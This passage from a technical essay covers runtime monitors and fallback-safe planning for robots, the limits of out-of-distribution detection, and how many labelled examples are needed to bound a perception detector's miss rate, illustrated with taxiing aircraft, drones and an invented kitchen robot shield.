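A fallback helps only if the robot can still carry it out when the trigger fires. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this requirement into the robot's ordinary planning. It first identifies *recovery sets*, sets of states where the robot can remain safe without the distrusted perception system. For a delivery drone, one might be "landed in a field".

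At every step, the controller makes two plans, one towards the robot's goal and one into a recovery set. Both must begin with the same action, so the robot can still switch to the recovery plan if the monitor triggers at the next step. The recovery plan allows for wind and normal perception errors, and it relies only on sensors that the researchers assume will keep working.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where landing was unsafe. With this method, it slowed near the road and crossed only after finding a fallback that would take it safely to the far side. A drone that began planning its fallback after losing vision crash-landed on the road.

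The same method can calibrate the monitor to limit missed failures. The designers record runs in which the perception error exceeds a chosen limit, and note the monitor's score at the first such step of each run. From these scores they choose a threshold such that the probability of failing to trigger by the first excessive error is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + d,

where δ is the risk they select, n is the number of recorded runs with an excessive error, and d measures how different the conditions in use are from those in calibration. It ranges from 0, for identical conditions, to 1. Considering only the first error in each run avoids having to assume that errors in successive frames are independent. But d is unknown for a new kitchen, so deployment shift weakens this guarantee as well.

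The researchers tested the system on a simulated aircraft taxiing in changing weather. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and rain made its estimates so poor that the unprotected aircraft ran off the runway. The fallback was to brake, and the monitor was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and reconstructs images but does poorly on unfamiliar ones.

After calibration on 100 runs, the rate of missed failures in 900 test runs stayed within the bound at every setting, with almost no false triggers even when the bound was 5 per cent. With a bound of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80 per cent of the runs that the monitor interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. The calibration and test runs had the same mixture of weather, so these results show that a few trial runs can prepare a monitor for expected changes, such as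 rain, but not how it would handle an unexpected change.

A kitchen shield could use the same idea, though nobody has tested it. Suppose its fallback is to assume that the gripper is contaminated. On the shelf above the salad bowl, that assumption leaves the robot stuck. As well as applying its usual test, the shield should therefore permit an action only if

(x′, contaminated) ∈ W for every position x′ that may follow.

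Having a fallback means the robot can never use the shelf, even when it is clean and its labels are correct. It can still visit the bowl, because it can always withdraw from there.

### Time to think

The 2024 paper by Sinha and colleagues extends the method to language models that need time to choose between several fallbacks. When the fast monitor flags an observation, the drone follows a path that keeps every available recovery set within reach until the language model responds. The model then chooses a recovery set or dismisses the alarm. In one demonstration, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the monitor, and the model correctly let the drone continue to its landing site.

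In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery set that the model chose. It succeeded in 23 per cent with the 2023 method, which does not allow for the model's delay, and in 15 per cent with no advance planning. The simulation assumed that an answer would take at most 1.5 seconds, but GPT-4 was measured at 19 seconds. A slower model would need a longer safe path, which may not exist. Reaching the chosen recovery set also does not show that the choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of aircraft scenes, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous oddities and wrongly called for a fallback in 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

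Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, run the slow reasoning before an alarm sounds. While the robot is working normally, a vision-language model identifies places the robot could retreat to, such as empty flat roofs for a drone. Another model lists kinds of danger, such as "near human". When an alarm sounds, the robot plans a path to one of the stored places and avoids regions whose descriptions are unusually similar to a listed danger.

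The best of three embedding models recognised 82 per cent of the unsafe descriptions and 98 per cent of the safe ones recorded by a legged robot in a room under construction. The other two recognised 51 and 59 per cent of the unsafe descriptions, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The method also assumes that the robot already has a monitor that raises alerts.

Some newer monitors are much faster than the language models of 2024. *RoboMonitor* (2026), which watches for failures in a robot's task, takes about 0.2 seconds per window of observations. It detected 11 of 12 failures in 40 simulated trials and 15 of 18 in 40 real ones, with no false triggers in either set. Zero in 40 trials is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to about 7 per cent. Because the monitor detects task failures, it might miss unsafe behaviour when the robot completes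 its task, such as serving a contaminated salad.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduced the response time of a vision-language model for cars to about half a second, partly by storing its weights with fewer bits. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in that time. When compressed with one method, the model detected only 10.6 per cent of hazards. Designers therefore need to measure detection rates on the compressed model that will run on the robot, since the original model's rates may not apply.

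In their vessel trial, Christensen and colleagues ran the whole sequence from alert to human control five times on the water. A person raised each alert by hand, and the language model took about 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The trial shows that a robot can perform a fallback and hand over control, but not whether it can detect when to do so.

### What unfamiliarity cannot reveal

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar images would miss some wrong labels and flag some correct ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector mislabels 10 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the rest. It makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 95 on familiar ones. Flagging every unfamiliar image would catch only about a third of the errors, and 90 per cent of the flagged images would have correct labels. The test would flag an unfamiliar blue plastic sink even if the detector for w labelled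 it correctly, and would miss an ordinary beetroot that the detector for m repeatedly mislabelled.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that a low confidence score or an unusual feature pattern does not establish that an image came from a different source. The network may have learned no feature that separates new images from old ones, and the best way to measure distance depends on the new images, which the designers do not yet have. Improving these scores may not help detect wrong labels either. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs generally do worse at detecting incorrect predictions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) recommends testing both abilities together, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

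A proposition's meaning may change without any visible change in the images. If the new kitchen's owner decides that rinsing without soap no longer counts as washing, images of rinsing will look the same as before. Every score will be low, and the detector will report w with high confidence. Only someone who knows about the new policy can correct this, so a change of policy or menu should prompt a review of the labels.

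A monitor can also raise false alarms when everything in a new environment looks unfamiliar. In the driving test, the image-embedding monitor flagged 5 per cent of normal observations when its stored examples included the same routes, but 57 per cent when they came only from other routes. In a new kitchen, such a monitor would keep the robot in its fallback for most of the day. Text embeddings avoided this problem because a description such as "a car at a junction" stays the same when the scenery changes. But if the description omits the heat lamps that are making the detector fail, a monitor using text embeddings may miss the failure.

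Before recalibrating the monitor on images from the new kitchen, the designers need to check the detector's labels on a sample of them. Recalibration would stop the false triggers, but if nobody has labelled the images, it would also make the monitor accept conditions in which the detector may be wrong.

Theory suggests that no general-purpose monitor can remove these limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) identifies a condition that a problem must meet for an algorithm to learn OOD detection, and proves that in some settings no algorithm can. One obstacle is that new inputs may look exactly like old ones, in which case any rule that accepts the old ones must also accept the new ones. Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

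*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. The stronger definition, *uniform* learnability, requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given kind, while the weaker one lets the amount depend on the particular problem. But a designer who does not know how the next kitchen will differ from the last still cannot tell whether the monitor has seen enough data.

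## How can the labels be tested before the shield is relied on?

To measure how often the detector for m misses raw chicken in the new kitchen, someone has to collect examples there, label them by hand and count the mistakes. A monitor for unfamiliar images cannot measure this. The designers should finalize the detector, its threshold and any filter before the count starts. They should count mistakes in the labels that reach the automaton, since a vote over five frames can remove a brief touch that the raw detector caught.

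### How many examples are enough?

Suppose the detector misses none of n contacts with meat. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the miss rate p at which so good a result would still occur 5 per cent of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 300, p is 0.99 per cent, so the designers can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A two-sided 95 per cent interval allows 2.5 per cent at each end, which raises the upper limit to 1.2 per cent. If the detector misses some contacts, p is the miss rate that would give a 5 per cent chance of that many misses or fewer, and the designers need a larger sample to get the same bound.

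| Misses found | Contacts needed to bound the miss rate at 1% | Contacts needed to bound it at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The contacts must be independent. Three hundred frames from ten long contacts are closer to ten examples than to 300, and with no misses in ten examples, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 26 per cent. A far better sample has one frame from each of 300 contacts, spread over different days, cuts of meat and lighting conditions.

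For the limits on the kitchen rule's six error rates to all hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, each limit needs about 99.2 per cent confidence. This raises the number of contacts needed from 300 to 477.

Retesting can also let an inadequate detector pass. A detector that misses 1 per cent of contacts has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 contacts with no misses. If its designers make a small adjustment that doesn't improve it after each failure, then test it again on a fresh sample, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 22 per cent. Requiring zero misses in a small sample can also reject a good detector. One that misses only 0.3 per cent of contacts would fail the same test 59 per cent of the time, so the designers may prefer a larger sample in which they allow one or two misses.

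False alarms need to be measured on a sample from the situations where they do damage. For w, the sample should contain frames of a contaminated gripper, including some where the gripper is greasy or wet. The map the shield uses to locate the salad needs a separate check, usually by a person who walks round the kitchen with a list.

### From an error table to a moving aircraft

How often the robot would contaminate a salad depends on both the detector's error rates and what the robot does next. In a *closed-loop* model, the detector's output determines the robot's action, which determines the next state and therefore which errors are possible.

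Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model for Boeing's experimental taxiing system. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true position produced each estimate. Dividing each count by the total for its true position gave probabilities, which replaced the camera and the network in the model. Adding the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement gave a Markov chain, a model in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. A model-checking program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. Badithela and colleagues construct the same kind of chain for their car and pedestrian.

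The network estimated the distance class correctly in 62 per cent of images overall, but its accuracy was 84 per cent on the centreline, 36 per cent at the far right and 25 per cent at the far left. The low accuracy at the far positions is dangerous because a single wrong move from either one takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

In the published model, an aircraft that starts straight on the centreline has a 27 per cent chance of turning right by mistake and a 12 per cent chance of turning left. After the mistaken right turn, it has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again, which counts as turning too far. After the mistaken left turn, the chance of a second left turn is below 0.01 per cent. The network recognises a left heading 96 per cent of the time and a right heading 52 per cent of the time, so the controller almost always corrects a mistaken left turn but often fails to correct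 a mistaken right turn.

The same model can estimate how often the system aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on the network's internal activity that rejected 18 per cent of the images. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The check raised the accuracy of the heading estimate from 70 to 76 per cent and lowered the probability of both kinds of failure, and the calculated probability of aborting was tiny. That last result depends heavily on the assumption that rejections are independent. Ten independent rejections have a probability of about 1 in 30 million, but if glare causes the first rejection, it will probably still be there for the next nine pictures.

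For a shield, the equivalent of an abort is a stuck state. Scarbro and colleagues recommend analysing, before deployment, how often an agent will get stuck, as they did in their taxiing study.

The table's smallest counts should be treated with caution. None of the 398 images from the far-left position produced an estimate of "right of the centreline", but that is still compatible with an error rate of 0.75 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues treated such unobserved errors as impossible so that they could compute confidence intervals, though in the one case where they could include these errors, the interval hardly changed. Even with this simplification, they could not compute intervals beyond four steps in two hours. A precaution that takes less computation is to rerun the model with each important error rate at its upper limit.

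### One table for each condition

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91 per cent on the bright images and 54 per cent on the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centreline in 40 steps, given that it starts aligned with it at least 90 per cent of the time.

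| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled table is wrong for every airport that is reliably bright or reliably dark. A kitchen with heat lamps likewise needs separate tables for when the lamps are on and off.

Watson and colleagues prove a rule for cases where the designers do not know in what order conditions will change. It requires every period, whatever its lighting, to have a failure probability of at most ε and to end with the system in a condition no worse than the one assumed at its start. The failure probability over k periods, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit for ten periods is 9.6 per cent. In the kitchen, a person could meet the second requirement by washing the gripper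 and resetting the automaton at the end of each period.

### The kitchen rule in a closed loop

In this invented example, the robot does two kinds of job. In a meat job, it touches raw meat, spends 20 steps on the bench and then reaches for the salad. In a clean job, it touches no meat, spends 20 steps on the bench and then reaches for the shelf above the salad. The shield lets the robot reach for the salad or the shelf only if the tracked state is clean.

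Let u be the probability that the tracked state is clean, f_m the false-alarm rate for m and f_w the false-alarm rate for w. After each step on the bench,

u′ = u(1 − f_m) + (1 − u)f_w.

A meat job starts with u equal to the miss rate for m, and a clean job starts with u = 1. If the detector for m misses 2 per cent of contacts, f_m = 0.02 and f_w = 0.001, the first step of a meat job gives u = 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0206. After 20 steps u is 0.030, which is the probability that the shield lets a contaminated gripper touch the salad.

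The table compares three pairs of detectors under the assumptions that m and w each hold in 1 per cent of frames, that the detector for w misses no real washes, and that errors at different steps are independent.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed contacts with meat | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| False alarms for m, per step | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| False alarms for w, per step | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
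| Accuracy for m | 98.0% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy for w | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Meat jobs that contaminate the salad | 3% | 21% | 16% |
| Clean jobs with a needless block | 33% | 2% | 30% |
| Clean jobs that end stuck on the shelf | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Pair B has the best accuracy but contaminates the most salads. Pair C's accuracy for w is within one percentage point of A's, yet C contaminates more than five times as many salads as A. Unlike accuracy, the loop counts an error only when it changes what the robot does, and counts it again for every step its effect lasts.

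Even with the model, the choice between A and B depends on how bad each error is, because A needlessly blocks a third of clean jobs. If both kinds of job are equally common and stuck runs are rare enough to ignore, B is better only if a contaminated salad is less than 1.7 times as bad as a needless block, which few kitchens would accept.

It also shows where more labelling would help. Suppose the 0.1 per cent false-wash rate came from one false alarm in 1,000 independent frames. The upper limit is then 0.47 per cent, and using that in the model raises pair A's contamination rate from 3 to almost 9 per cent. Labelling another few thousand frames of dirty grippers would help more here than labelling another few hundred images of meat.

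Independence remains the weakest assumption, so the designers should compare the model's predictions with counts from recordings of whole jobs.

### The nearest test of reuse

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learned safety rules from one set of recordings and enforced them in different simulators on robots that had not been trained with the rules. The rules are formulas over numerical signals such as speed, clearance and time to collision. Human driving logs yielded rules about red lights, speed and following distance. Recordings of people steering a robot along pavements yielded 17 limits, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres.

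The recordings contained only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers made bad examples by altering good ones, for instance by speeding them up or moving people closer. A search program then looked for formulas that accepted the originals and rejected the altered copies. Varying the size of the alterations sixteenfold changed the learned thresholds by a median of only 0.6 per cent.

For each possible action, the shield checks a five-step prediction against the rules. If the robot's choice would break a rule and a person or vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the largest safety margin. The researchers kept the same rules for each new robot but adjusted the shield's other settings.

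| Test | Violations without shield | With shield | Task success without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (Bench2Drive) | 14 collisions, 13 red lights run | 4 collisions, 3 red lights run | 32 routes completed | 30 routes completed |
| Indoor navigation (HA-VLN-CE), network with memory | 38.1% of episodes ended in a collision | 18.5% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Indoor navigation, network without memory | 30.1% | 5.2% | 32.1% | 32.7% |

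Each indoor row covers 1,839 episodes, run once with the shield and once without, and neither change in task success is statistically significant. This is good evidence that a learned rule can prevent harm in an environment other than the one it was learned in, with little loss of task success. The driving result supports the same conclusion but is based on far fewer events.

The indoor tests used no detectors. HA-VLN-CE gives the shield every person's true position, and Nukapotula and colleagues state that the shield's signals were "computed without perception". For the driving test, they describe the driving model's camera but do not say where the shield gets its clearances and traffic-light information. They also ran a real wheeled robot in an office with a learned detector for people and objects, but a hand-set clearance limit of one metre, rather than the learned rule, triggered the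 avoidance manoeuvres.

Errors in estimated clearance could have a large effect. If the minimum clearance is 0.48 metres, overestimating depth by 0.2 metres would let the robot come within 0.28 metres of a person while every check passed. Rerunning the same 1,839 episodes with clearances estimated from the robot's own camera would measure this effect, and the simulator's true positions would show which collisions were caused by the detector and which by the rule.

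The rule makes mistakes even when given exact signals. It flagged 52 per cent of 1,696 recorded contacts with people and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of 2,599 periods without contact. The 17 pavement limits also apply to each moment separately, so a wrong reading does not affect later checks. The kitchen rule would be a harder test because it depends on a remembered state.

No published experiment appears to have transferred a learned safety rule to a new environment and enforced it there using learned detectors. One may exist under another name, because the relevant work is spread across robotics, formal verification and machine learning.

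### Propositions that are rare or dangerous

Touching raw meat is rare but easy to stage. The designers can have the robot touch 300 pieces of meat in an afternoon and throw the food away. But people setting up a contact tend to put it in full view, which can make the detector look more accurate than it is. Three hundred visible contacts without a miss place no limit on the miss rate for contacts hidden behind the robot's arm, so the designers have to stage some of those too.

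Other propositions are dangerous to make true. Testing the detector for "a hand is near the blade" 300 times with a real hand and a moving blade would be too dangerous. With 20 carefully supervised examples and no misses, the miss rate could still be 14 per cent. Testers can collect a larger sample with a stationary blade or a realistic dummy hand, provided that the detector responds to them as it would to a real hand near a moving blade.

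Simulation can supply almost any number of cases. Watson and colleagues also analysed a small simulated racing car, for which they generated 1,000 sensor readings for every state on every type of track segment, so every row of its error table had plenty of data. The failure probability was 6.9 per cent for four right turns in succession and 33.8 per cent for four left turns, a weakness that a few laps in one direction would not have revealed. Simulation can also supply examples that would be unethical to collect in the real world, such as the 1,696 contacts with people in EvoPlan.

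A simulator is also the right place to test the logic around the detector. An early version of the EvoPlan shield checked only the clearance in front of the robot, one step ahead. People crossing from the side caused 65 per cent of the remaining collisions. Image labelling would not have revealed this fault, which the researchers fixed by checking clearance in all directions over the whole five-step prediction.

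A simulator cannot establish the real detector's error rates, because these depend on details such as steam, grease and reflections that the simulator may draw wrongly or leave out. The designers can test the simulator's realism on a proposition that is safe to stage. If the simulator predicts a miss rate of 0.5 per cent for m and the detector misses 9 of 300 real contacts, the real rate is almost certainly above 1 per cent and the simulated rates need correcting. Good agreement on meat would be some evidence, but not proof, that the simulator also draws hands well.

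If neither staging nor simulation gives a credible limit, the shield should not depend on the detector for that proposition. One alternative is a light curtain, which stops the blade when anything interrupts a beam and doesn't require an image of a hand. Without such a sensor, the shield can assume a hand is present whenever the blade is moving, but the robot then cannot take any action that the rule forbids near a hand during that time.
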